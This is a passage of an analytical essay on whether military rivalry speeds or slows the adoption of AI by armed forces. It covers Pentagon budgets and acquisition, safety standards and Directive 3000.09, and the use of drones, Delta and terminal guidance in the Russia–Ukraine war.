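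AI's share of the budget was too small for AI to have been driving the growth of the whole budget. Wallace's test does not quite measure share, though, since a small item can grow very quickly.

The Pentagon has since asked for much more, although for a broader category than the one Bloomberg counted. Its request for fiscal year 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. That is about 4% of the $1.45 trillion total. The whole request would have increased defence spending by 44%, far above Wallace's threshold.

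But most of the AI money is in the part of the request that Congress is least likely to approve. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drones and drone defences into a $350 billion package that needs a separate bill. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of that size was "not going to happen". Without the $46 billion, AI and command and control together would get at most $12.5 billion, or roughly 1% of the remaining budget, which is the share Scharre gave.

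The Senate's alternative, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, would spend nearly $1.1 trillion in all, probably less than 10% more than the year before, even without adjusting for inflation. It includes $6.2 billion for drones and drone defences. Of this, $3 billion is extra money for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which would still be a large increase, since the group received only $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

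American spending on autonomy is growing very fast from a very low base, and AI remains a small part of the budget. Scharre's verdict on Wallace's test still looks right, though the case for it is weaker than in 2021. Even a 44% rise would not have been enough to meet the test, because Wallace also requires that a rival's spending jump at the same time and that rivalry be the cause. Rogers said any smaller package would have to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget, and neither country is a military equal of the United States.

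### Undertested systems without an arms race

Scharre does not find the low spending reassuring. Skipping tests saves money, so a country can field unsafe AI on a small budget. He fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side accepts less testing to field a system first.

Armed forces are used to accidents. Accidents accounted for nearly 32% of deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 people. Commanders regard some of these deaths as a tragic but unavoidable part of preparing for war, and may accept an unreliable system if they think they need what it can do.

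Scharre's most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. This is good evidence that military developers will skip tests to save time, but weaker evidence that rivalry makes them do so. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre mentions no foreign competitor close to fielding a similar aircraft. A race with China could create the same pressure, but an ordinary budget cycle can also create it.

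The F-35 fighter shows that a slow procurement programme is not necessarily a cautious one. The aircraft took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's acquisition chief later called "acquisition malpractice".

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre suggested that China's armed forces might take greater risks with testing because they feel behind. Similarly, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, weaker teams choose less safety when each team knows only its own capability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect in its title. If this is right, American officials who boast about their lead could be making Chinese weapons less safe. Scharre advises governments not to talk about an "AI arms race", since a rival that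 believes there is one has more reason to skip tests.

### Where the model fits armed forces badly

*Racing to the Precipice* describes a contest for one transformative invention, in which the first team to finish takes all the gains and the others only live with the consequences. Armies, however, acquire AI through many separate systems, and a good drone is useful even to the second army that fields one. In peacetime, falling a year behind may do an army little harm. The model fits better during a war, when a temporary advantage can decide a battle, and it fits best if a single superintelligent system would give its owner a decisive advantage.

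The model is also built so that every precaution lowers a team's score, but many real precautions make a weapon more effective. A test that reveals why a drone loses its target delays the drone, but the army then gets one that hits its target. Scharre also argues that better testing would make American systems more effective as well as safer.

Suppose the model is changed so that precautions restore half of what they subtract from a team's score, which becomes c − s/2. The follower then has to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader can maintain a safety level of s = 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If precautions restored everything they subtract, no team would have a reason to skip them. This change to the model applies only to faults that make a weapon less useful to its owner.

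*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points to another assumption of the original model, that a disaster hurts every team equally. A faulty weapon usually hurts whoever is near it. If it kills the soldiers using it, their army has a reason to be careful, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model in which only the player who skips precautions risks a setback. If it kills civilians in another country, the army may have less reason to be careful than any team in the original model, where a disaster also hurts the team that causes it.

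Finally, these models treat each team as a single person choosing a level of safety. In an army, the official who wants to field a system quickly is rarely the one who tests it or has to rely on it in combat. Scharre says that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust and secure equipment. A minister who fears China can order everyone to move faster, but the testers and commanders may still refuse to trust the system.

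## The case that armed forces adopt slowly and cautiously

Before a soldier can rely on an AI system, many people have to specify what it must do, pay for it, test it, approve it for a military network and teach a unit to use it. Those who expect armed forces to be slow think that fear of a rival hurries these people much less than political speeches suggest. They add that officers have their own reason to be careful, because their troops are often the first to suffer when a weapon fails.

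### Races in separate industries

Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but others can apply its argument about races to armies. They define an AI arms race as a contest in which competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight, so that reckless competitors may drive out careful ones. In similar races, American steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and garment factories neglected safety while other people bore the consequences. Those races ended when regulation made the companies bear the consequences themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI races to be "sector specific" and want each sector to have its own rules.

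Narayanan and Kapoor give one example of an industry in which competition rewarded caution and one in which it did not. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Among social media companies, TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators reacted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference partly by how easily people can trace a harm to its cause. A car crash is easy to see, while researchers still disagree about how social media feeds affect their users.

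Armies use some technology whose failures would harm their own side and some whose failures would mainly harm others. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, competition should make armies careful about a drone that might hit their own trench, but do little to make them careful about software that might put the wrong person on a target list.

They also doubt that countries will race each other to adopt unsafe AI, because a country's poor regulation mostly harms its own people. They point to nuclear power, where the danger was local and public backlash held the industry back in many countries. They accept that a government in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win. But when they wrote, American and Chinese rhetoric was about building models, and they had "not seen a corresponding rush to adopt AI haphazardly". Their argument does not rule out a race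 to increase AI capabilities.

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described the talk of a race as mainly about models. That description no longer fits, because American rhetoric has since turned to adoption as well. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It directed the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who objected. The order does not prove that deployment has sped up.

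In an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, James Lewis argues that comparing AI competition to an arms race is misleading. Before the First World War, Britain and its rivals could count each other's battleships. He says AI, by contrast, is a software tool that is hard to make lethal, and private companies build most of it to earn money. Lewis thinks commentators assume better software brings greater power and overlook "the many intermediate steps and difficulties."

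### Money and the capacity to change

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the unit cost and on whether armies can buy the underlying technology commercially. The organisational change is greatest when an innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

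Horowitz's best example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it was the world's best navy at using battleships, so it first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz thinks leading armed forces often struggle with disruptive inventions because officers find it hard to argue for change in an organisation that already believes it is ahead.

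Under this theory, the same force should adopt some uses of AI faster than others. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Horowitz discusses, set out to automate the analysis of drone video. Such software saves analysts work and threatens few important people. Replacing crewed fighters with swarms of cheap drones would threaten an air force's most senior officers, so it should take much longer, even if the drones are excellent.

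Rivalry probably does more to raise military budgets than to change how armed forces are organised. A frightened legislature can double a budget in a year, but it cannot as quickly create new career paths in an army or persuade pilots that they matter less. The Pentagon's contracts with civilian AI companies suggest that much of the software is already available to buy. If so, organisation is the main obstacle to adoption, and extra money will do little to remove it.

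The Pentagon is also trying to change its organisation. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the armed services were also due to receive instructions on career fields for robotics. These are sensible answers to the problem Horowitz describes, since they give officers who work with drones a route to promotion and a powerful backer. The command is meant to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, which is fast for a new headquarters, but opening it will not by itself change how a brigade fights. It also needs authorisation from Congress, although according to the memo the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass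 a law.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks countries gain lasting power from technologies such as electricity by spreading them through many industries, and that inventing them first matters less. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained many more ordinary engineers and spread machine tools through its factories. Ding attributes much of the American rise to this. A government that accepted his argument would worry less about which country had the best model and more about how many of its own people could use a good one. Training those people takes years, and buying them access to a model does not replace that training.

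### From a requirement to a trained unit

Suppose the US Army wants a new reconnaissance drone with software that finds enemy vehicles. It starts with a requirement, which states what the system must do. Senior officers can reject the idea at this stage or add demands. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, names overly prescriptive requirements as a persistent cause of delay. The Pentagon often sets requirements years in advance, so a drone that meets all of them can be obsolete by the time it is delivered.

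The drone then needs a place in the budget. The Pentagon usually starts preparing a budget about two years before it can spend the money. The Army's budget staff, the defence secretary's office, the White House and Congress can each remove the drone. When Congress misses its deadline and temporarily extends the previous year's budget, the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes. An AI model that was among the best when the Army wrote its request could be several generations old before the first payment.

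Next, a senior official called the milestone decision authority has to approve the plan for buying the drone, and can halt the programme at each major decision point. A contracting officer runs the competition for the contract. If a losing company protests to GAO, the Army usually has to hold off work until GAO rules, which can take up to 100 days.

Engineers then test the drone during development, and ordinary soldiers try it in realistic conditions. In a major programme this can take years, and the Pentagon's independent test office has to report on the results before full-rate production. A bad report gives Congress and the milestone authority a reason to stop the programme, though the test office has no simple veto of its own. The Pentagon also requires every weapon programme, even those on fast tracks, to undergo repeated cybersecurity tests. The guidebook that GAO used sets out six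 phases. Testers establish the security requirements, map the ways an enemy could get in, and work with the developers to look for known weaknesses. They then attack the system as an enemy would. In the last two phases, they look for weaknesses again during operational testing and attack a unit that is using the system to see whether it can still carry out its mission.

Before the software can run on an official network, it also needs an authority to operate. A designated official reviews the security evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This often takes months and sometimes more than a year. Another command may want its own review before allowing the same software on its network.

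Finally, the Army has to deliver the drone and train people to use it. The Pentagon declares "initial operational capability" when some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. A commander can still decide not to use it if the soldiers don't trust it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes an augmented-reality headset for infantry that has not reached operational use after three programmes in eight years.

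According to GAO's annual assessment, 43 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes had reached initial capability, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take an average of 149 months, more than 12 years. The real average will probably be longer, because GAO left out several badly delayed programmes that have not set new dates.

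The Pentagon has a faster route, the "middle tier", which is meant to produce a prototype or a fielded system within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, which usually means nobody had yet shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Eight programmes now on the route began with such technology, and seven of them still have not matured it. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years, but it was an easy case because it was a new version of an old aircraft.

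Like the F-35, these programmes were slow but not cautious. Officials hoped to save years by starting them before the technology worked, but then spent those years finishing the research. GAO wants the Pentagon to require mature technology at the start or to develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon has agreed. If GAO is right, pressure from China could delay weapons by tempting officials to start programmes too soon.

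### Whether software can avoid these delays

The 12-year average comes mostly from ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites. An AI company has already built its model when the Pentagon asks for it, and can deliver copies without manufacturing anything. The Pentagon gave millions of its staff access to commercial models through a website, GenAI.mil, in far less than 12 years. It also has a separate route for buying software, which GAO's assessment did not cover. In March 2025 Hegseth made that route the preferred one for all software in weapon systems. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026.

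This is a strong objection to using GAO's figures as a forecast for AI, though software can also be slow. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a largely software-based ground system for controlling GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme was not acting on user feedback, so the list of unsolved problems kept growing.

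How quickly armed forces adopt AI probably depends on what other systems the software has to work with. A chatbot that summarises documents needs a network and a security approval. Software that steers a missile can't be fielded until the missile is built and the two have been tested together. Frequent updates help commercial AI improve quickly, but they are awkward for weapons because the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. If a company replaces its model every few months, the Army must either keep repeating the tests or keep using an old version.

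So the objection works best for the deployment of office software, and much less well for weapons.

### Why officers distrust unproven weapons

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot could identify and engage targets largely by itself, and its crews had only seconds to judge whether the system was right. An officer who remembers such cases has good reason to ask how often a new system mistakes a friend for an enemy. Misfires and friendly fire kill an army's own people, waste its scarce weapons and make allies reluctant to fight alongside it.

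Mistakes with a new tool can also lead to an investigation and end an officer's career, whereas ignoring the tool in peacetime seldom does. Sullivan is right that courts seldom punish armed forces for their mistakes, but officers also answer to superiors. Even NSPM-11, which aims to speed adoption, keeps some of this personal responsibility. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), it makes commanders at every level personally accountable for preventing AI from censoring speech, embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorised surveillance.

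But Scharre observes that commanders may accept an unreliable system if they need it. Armies kept buying the Patriot after 2003 because it could shoot down missiles. Fear of failure is therefore likely to delay AI tools of unclear value more than tools that visibly save a unit under attack.

Defence engineers also work to much older safety standards than AI companies do. The Pentagon's main one, MIL-STD-882, requires them to eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the risk where they cannot. Engineers grade each hazard by how much harm it could do and how likely it is. A hazard that could kill someone goes in the worst category, and if the risk remains high, the programme manager needs approval from the service's top acquisition official to accept it. The standard requires the most thorough checks where software can control dangerous equipment without leaving a person time to intervene.

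Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the practice of setting limits on acceptable risk to the nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, asked how much risk a society would tolerate for a technology's benefits. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life. Commercial AI has no such agreed limit. AI companies often use "safety" to mean that a model behaves as its developers intend, whereas a safety engineer wants to know how often a particular system will cause harm in a particular use. That is hard to assess for a general-purpose model because nobody has specified everything it will do.

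The two researchers also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it makes fewer mistakes than the average person. AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a weapon could outperform human operators on average and still do something no trained soldier would do. They think established safety principles would rule out many current AI systems for military use. If the Pentagon applied those principles strictly, it could set tougher requirements for the AI it buys than most hospitals do.

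But Khlaaf and Myers West wrote the paper because they fear that it won't. In their view, arms-race talk is helping AI companies replace the old standards with weaker ones. Starr himself thought that military organisations gave too much weight to collective benefits when they set limits on risk. The strict standard shows that defence officials know how to demand strong evidence, but they could decide to demand less of AI. Military safety standards can also set precedents for civilian ones, so weaker standards for weapons could lead to weaker standards for power stations. Rivalry could thus weaken civilian rules without anyone repealing them.

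### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012 and the current one in January 2023.

The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and realistic tests to show that a weapon works as intended. Most autonomous weapons need approval from a group of very senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization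 Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a provision that Congress added on the notification of these waivers.

It is hard to know how much the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons slows adoption. The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits and made the process easier to follow. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change". A clear procedure may even speed adoption, since nervous officials who do not know the rules might assume they forbid autonomous weapons.

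Secrecy makes the effect of the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons harder to measure. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the review or would, so outsiders cannot count the rejections. Developers can also avoid the review if their weapon qualifies as semi-autonomous, meaning it is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Two drones with the same software could fall into different categories if their users intend to operate them differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse such terms, which can lead to dangerous oversights when armed forces deploy the weapons.

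The directive may not last in its present form. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The 2023 text applies until the Pentagon replaces it.

In his letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) worried that a hasty revision would shorten testing or leave commanders less able to use their own judgement, and asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops. But a revision could also tighten the rules. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike, which would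 bring more systems under the policy.

Congress has also asked for more checks. The 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports further proposals in the Senate. The President wants fewer barriers to deployment, while some legislators who also worry about China want better evidence that the systems work.

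### Slowness as a weakness

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film-maker, agrees that Western armed forces are slow and thinks this will harm them. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), he calls the American and European defence establishments "rigid, slow-moving, and woefully out of touch with reality". He thinks the United States should have won its war with Iran but lost because it relied on expensive crewed aircraft and ships and lacked large forces of AI-enabled drones. He notes that a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, a number that, by his figures, Ukraine makes in 15 to 30 days.

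His account of the present supports those who expect slow adoption, but he disagrees with them about whether the slow pace can last. If AI "rewards flexible innovators", an army that waits for proof of its value may first see that proof when it loses a war, and the remaining armies will then have strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

His argument about Iran is hard to check. He imagines the United States sending tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day over Iran. Ukraine uses drones in comparable numbers, but mostly near a land front, where operators and supplies are close. His figures also count drones, many of which may contain little AI.

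Ferguson also treats slowness and caution as the same fault, but GAO's evidence suggests that many weapons are late because officials committed to them too early. An army could be both faster and more careful if it tested cheap prototypes sooner and dropped the bad ones. If it skipped the tests, it might just end up with 300,000 drones that the enemy can jam.

Rivalry does not reliably make armed forces adopt technology faster, even in war. Ferguson describes Russia as still "hostage to legacy institutions" after more than four years of fighting in Ukraine, while Ukrainian companies, working directly with front-line units, now revise their drones every few weeks.

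## Drones and targeting software in the Russia–Ukraine war

If military rivalry overrides institutional caution about AI anywhere, it is likely to do so in Ukraine, because few governments have had better reasons to set that caution aside. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 with a much larger army, and a Ukrainian unit that waits a year for a better weapon may lose its position in the meantime.

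Drones, software that finds and assigns targets, and AI that flies or aims a weapon are separate technologies, but people who cite the war as proof that armies adopt AI quickly often treat them as one. People steer most drones in Ukraine by remote control, which requires no AI. Both armies have adopted drones on an enormous scale, and Ukraine's army also relies heavily on targeting software, but the published figures show much less use of AI to steer weapons.

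### Drones by the million

Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, according to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), written after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. More than 1.5 million were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera, usually to crash it into a target and detonate its explosive. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts Ukrainian production in 2025 at nearly 5 million. President Zelensky said in July that output had reached 10 million a year and that he wanted to double it, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

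*Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (РБК-Україна, 2026), an article from a Ukrainian news agency, reports a similar estimate from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, who puts Ukraine's 2026 production at 8 to 9 million FPV drones, not counting other types. The article also cites Ukraine's General Staff, which expects Russia to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025. These numbers may be too high, because a country that depends on foreign aid has reasons to publicise both its own productivity and its enemy's. But Ukraine's defence ministry also reports a steep rise in the number of drones it receives. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of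 2025. That is a rise of almost 270%, not the 370% in the title, and it measures deliveries, not production.

Long-range drones are far scarcer. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) gives an average output of 300 a day, or roughly 110,000 a year.

In June 2026 CSIS estimated that drones flew about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Their share of the losses may be very different. The Ukrainian defence ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, up from about 105,800 in January, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). It attributes more than 320,000 Russian dead and seriously wounded to hits in 2026. A hit means that the drone reached its target, but not necessarily that it destroyed it.

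Whatever the exact numbers, drones have changed how both armies fight. Firsov says Russian infantry used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 and now attack in groups of two to four, because drone crews can see larger groups from above and send FPV drones after them. An army that has rebuilt its infantry tactics around a technology has fully adopted it. But this is evidence that drones have spread, and most of it would hold even if none of them used AI.

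### Delta and the software that finds targets

Ukraine uses so many drones that its army needs software to keep track of them. Volunteers began building Delta in 2015 or 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas, the eastern region where Russia had been fighting Ukraine since 2014. It is now the army's main battlefield management system. A reconnaissance crew that spots a Russian vehicle marks it on the shared map, which also shows information from satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports sent by chatbot. A commander can then choose a crew to attack, and the crew uploads a video of the result. ZN.ua's *Смертельна пастка на милю*, a Ukrainian report on a *New York Times* investigation, says Delta has cut the time between detection and strike to seconds, presumably when an armed drone is already nearby.

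By early 2025 almost every unit commander could see Delta's map on a phone or tablet, according to CSIS, and by that August the ministry had formally introduced the system at all levels. These facts don't show how many people use Delta or how much they rely on it. Records from Mission Control, the part of Delta in which units plan and log their missions, are more informative. РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) reports that soldiers entered more than 1.8 million mission results in September, compared with about 196,000 a month at the start of the year. Much of this ninefold increase probably comes from better record-keeping, since drone hits rose only about two and a half times between January and October, but logging on this scale shows that the software has become part of the army's daily work.

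Delta took about ten years to go from a volunteers' map to official use throughout the armed forces, not much less than the 11-year average that GAO found for major American weapons programmes. But Ukrainian commanders used Delta to defend Kyiv in 2022, more than three years before the ministry finished introducing it. The date of official approval is a poor measure of how fast a technology spread if approval came after widespread use.

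AI does only part of the work in Delta. The defence ministry's Avengers team trains models to recognise Russian equipment in drone video. In early 2025 these models mainly picked out video streams that needed attention and searched footage that people found hard to interpret, while human operators still did most of the classifying and logging. The ministry now says the Avengers system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, but that figure doesn't measure how often analysts act on what the system finds.

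Zvook, a network of microphones that detects low-flying drones and missiles by sound, is better evidence of dependence on AI. Its software distinguishes an approaching weapon from cars and birds, identifies the type, and usually puts it on Delta's map within 12 seconds. Many Ukrainian radar crews keep their radars off until Zvook raises an alert, because a transmitting radar may attract a Russian attack. They could not work this way without the software. CSIS gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, far lower than that of the sepsis tool that overwhelmed American doctors with alerts, but this figure doesn't cover the drones Zvook misses.

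Ukrainian soldiers still share a lot of intelligence in ordinary group chats, some of which receive thousands of messages a day. A Ukrainian company built Griselda, an AI system that extracts useful reports from these chats and transcribes intercepted Russian calls. Its founder estimates that it saves 99% of the human labour, though he has an interest in giving a high number. Griselda spread partly because soldiers could keep communicating as they already did, which avoided the kind of organisational change that Horowitz thinks slows adoption most.

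### How Ukraine loosened the brakes

Ukraine created Brave1 in 2023 to bring soldiers and manufacturers together. Brave1 helps companies find funding, arranges for soldiers to try the companies' inventions and passes on feedback from the front. It also runs an online marketplace where units can order equipment directly, so they can choose a drone that worked last month. In the American system, officials write a requirement years before a soldier sees the product.

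Units buy equipment partly with points, which they earn for hits on Russian targets. Soldiers upload video of a strike to Delta, specialists at Brave1 check it, and the unit spends the points on its next order. The scheme directs money towards units that use their equipment well and towards products that work, without a committee comparing them. The scheme also produces data for training AI. Avengers Labs, the ministry's platform for this, has about 5 million labelled battlefield images, most of them from Delta.

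The marketplace had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment by November 2026. That is small compared with an annual output of around 10 million drones, so central contracts presumably still supply most of what the army uses. Ukraine has added the marketplace as a quicker route alongside central procurement, and soldiers' choices there give the ministry evidence about what to buy in bulk.

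Ukraine also kept formal approval but made it fast. In the first nine months of 2024, the authorities approved 140 drone systems and 33 ground robots for use, more than four a week. They have begun to classify AI modules as separate products with their own rules for installation and use, which makes the modules easier to buy for different drones. Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon in early 2025, so it had no obvious equivalent of the senior review the Pentagon requires under Directive 3000.09.

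Updates are also quick. When Russia introduces a new drone, Zvook's engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings of its sound, and then they update every sensor remotely. Because Zvook only detects threats, a bad update might cause a missed alert or a false alarm but could not directly cause an attack. Ukraine's drone makers also retrain the models that recognise targets whenever Russian troops change their camouflage, and a mistake in those models can do more harm.

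"Test in Ukraine" extends this approach to foreign companies. Sullivan attributes the programme's speed to the absence of ordinary safeguards, but combat also shows quickly whether a weapon works. Combat is a much worse check on harm to civilians, and the points scheme does little to improve it because it awards points for what a camera can show at the moment of impact. A mistaken strike on a civilian may look like any other hit unless somebody investigates.

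### Terminal guidance, from jamming to combat

An FPV pilot has to keep a radio link to the drone until it hits. Russian troops therefore put jammers next to their most valuable equipment. A portable jammer drowns out the pilot's signal within 200 to 300 metres, so the drone loses contact during its final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and the picture may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit. Ukraine's jammers often interfere with its own drones as well.

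Terminal guidance software takes over for this last stretch of the flight. The pilot flies towards the target area and marks a target in the video while the drone is still outside the jammer's range. The software then steers the drone towards the marked object, even if the object moves or the link to the pilot fails. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections. Because a person has chosen the target, a drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

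Ukrainian companies were already selling terminal guidance as a small add-on in early 2025. One of them, The Fourth Law, charged roughly $50 to $100 for a module and had supplied dozens of drone manufacturers. Soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day, but they need much longer to master flying an FPV drone by hand. Because terminal guidance is cheap, quick to learn and obviously useful, it should have met few of the obstacles that delay AI in hospitals.

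Drones with AI enhancements were still rare in Ukraine at the end of 2024. That year Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built. In June 2026 CSIS described automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine, but did not say what share of drones had them. The share has probably risen a great deal, since 0.5% would hardly count as routine. It could now be 5% or 50%, and 50% would support the claim that armies adopt AI quickly much more strongly than 5% would.

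CSIS's 2025 study reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that crews need only one or two drones per target, where they used to need eight or nine. The second claim adds less support than it seems to, because it could have been calculated from the hit rates without counting any drones. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, a crew needs 1/p drones on average to get a hit, which is between 5 and 10 drones at the lower rates and about 1.3 to 1.4 at the higher ones.

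The hit rates come from interviews, and some of the people interviewed make or buy the software. CSIS describes no trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without it. A "success" can mean that the drone landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The software usually gets a drone to the tank, but the drone may miss the weak spot it would need to hit to destroy the tank. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so even if the higher rates are right, the software would multiply their success rate by roughly 1.4 to 2.7, much less than it would for a beginner.

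Ukraine's own records do not establish whether most drone missions succeed. The ministry claimed more than 2 million drone hits in 2026 by mid-November, and Mission Control had recorded just over 3 million strike missions by 1 October. These totals are hard to compare because they cover different dates and one mission may use several drones. Crews who earn points for hits also have less reason to log their misses.

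Suppose that CSIS's figures are right, that every drone Ukraine built in 2024 went on a strike, and that 10,000 of them had AI. If the AI drones hit 75% of the time and the others 15%, the AI drones would have made 7,500 hits and the others 298,500, so AI drones would account for about 2.5% of all hits. The technology could therefore have worked very well and still had little effect on the war that year.

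### Russia's garage inventors and its AI drones

Ferguson described Russia as hostage to its old institutions. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a companion study that Bondar published in April 2026, supports this description of the established arms industry but not of the army as a whole. Kronshtadt, which depended on state contracts, spent years promoting swarms of cooperating drones, but CSIS found no evidence that it had ever fielded one. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Ukrainian specialists who took apart its Orion drones found ordinary commercial parts and little sign of advanced onboard computing.

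Volunteers and civilian engineers built the first Molniya, a cheap strike drone made of foam and plywood, in garage workshops outside any official programme. Soldiers were using the drones by May 2024, and the state paid for mass production once they had proved useful. Later versions fly further, and one does reconnaissance over a satellite link. Andrei Belousov, Russia's defence minister, has said he is fully satisfied with this kind of decentralised production. Both armies have thus arrived at a similar method, in which small workshops try many ideas cheaply and the state pays to mass-produce the few that prove useful in combat.

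CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russia has shifted priority from a single command system for all its forces to tactical programs for specific tasks. Russian drone units now use Glaz/Groza, a set of tools civilians developed for the front, and Moscow is hurrying to build Svod, an equivalent of Ukraine's Delta system.

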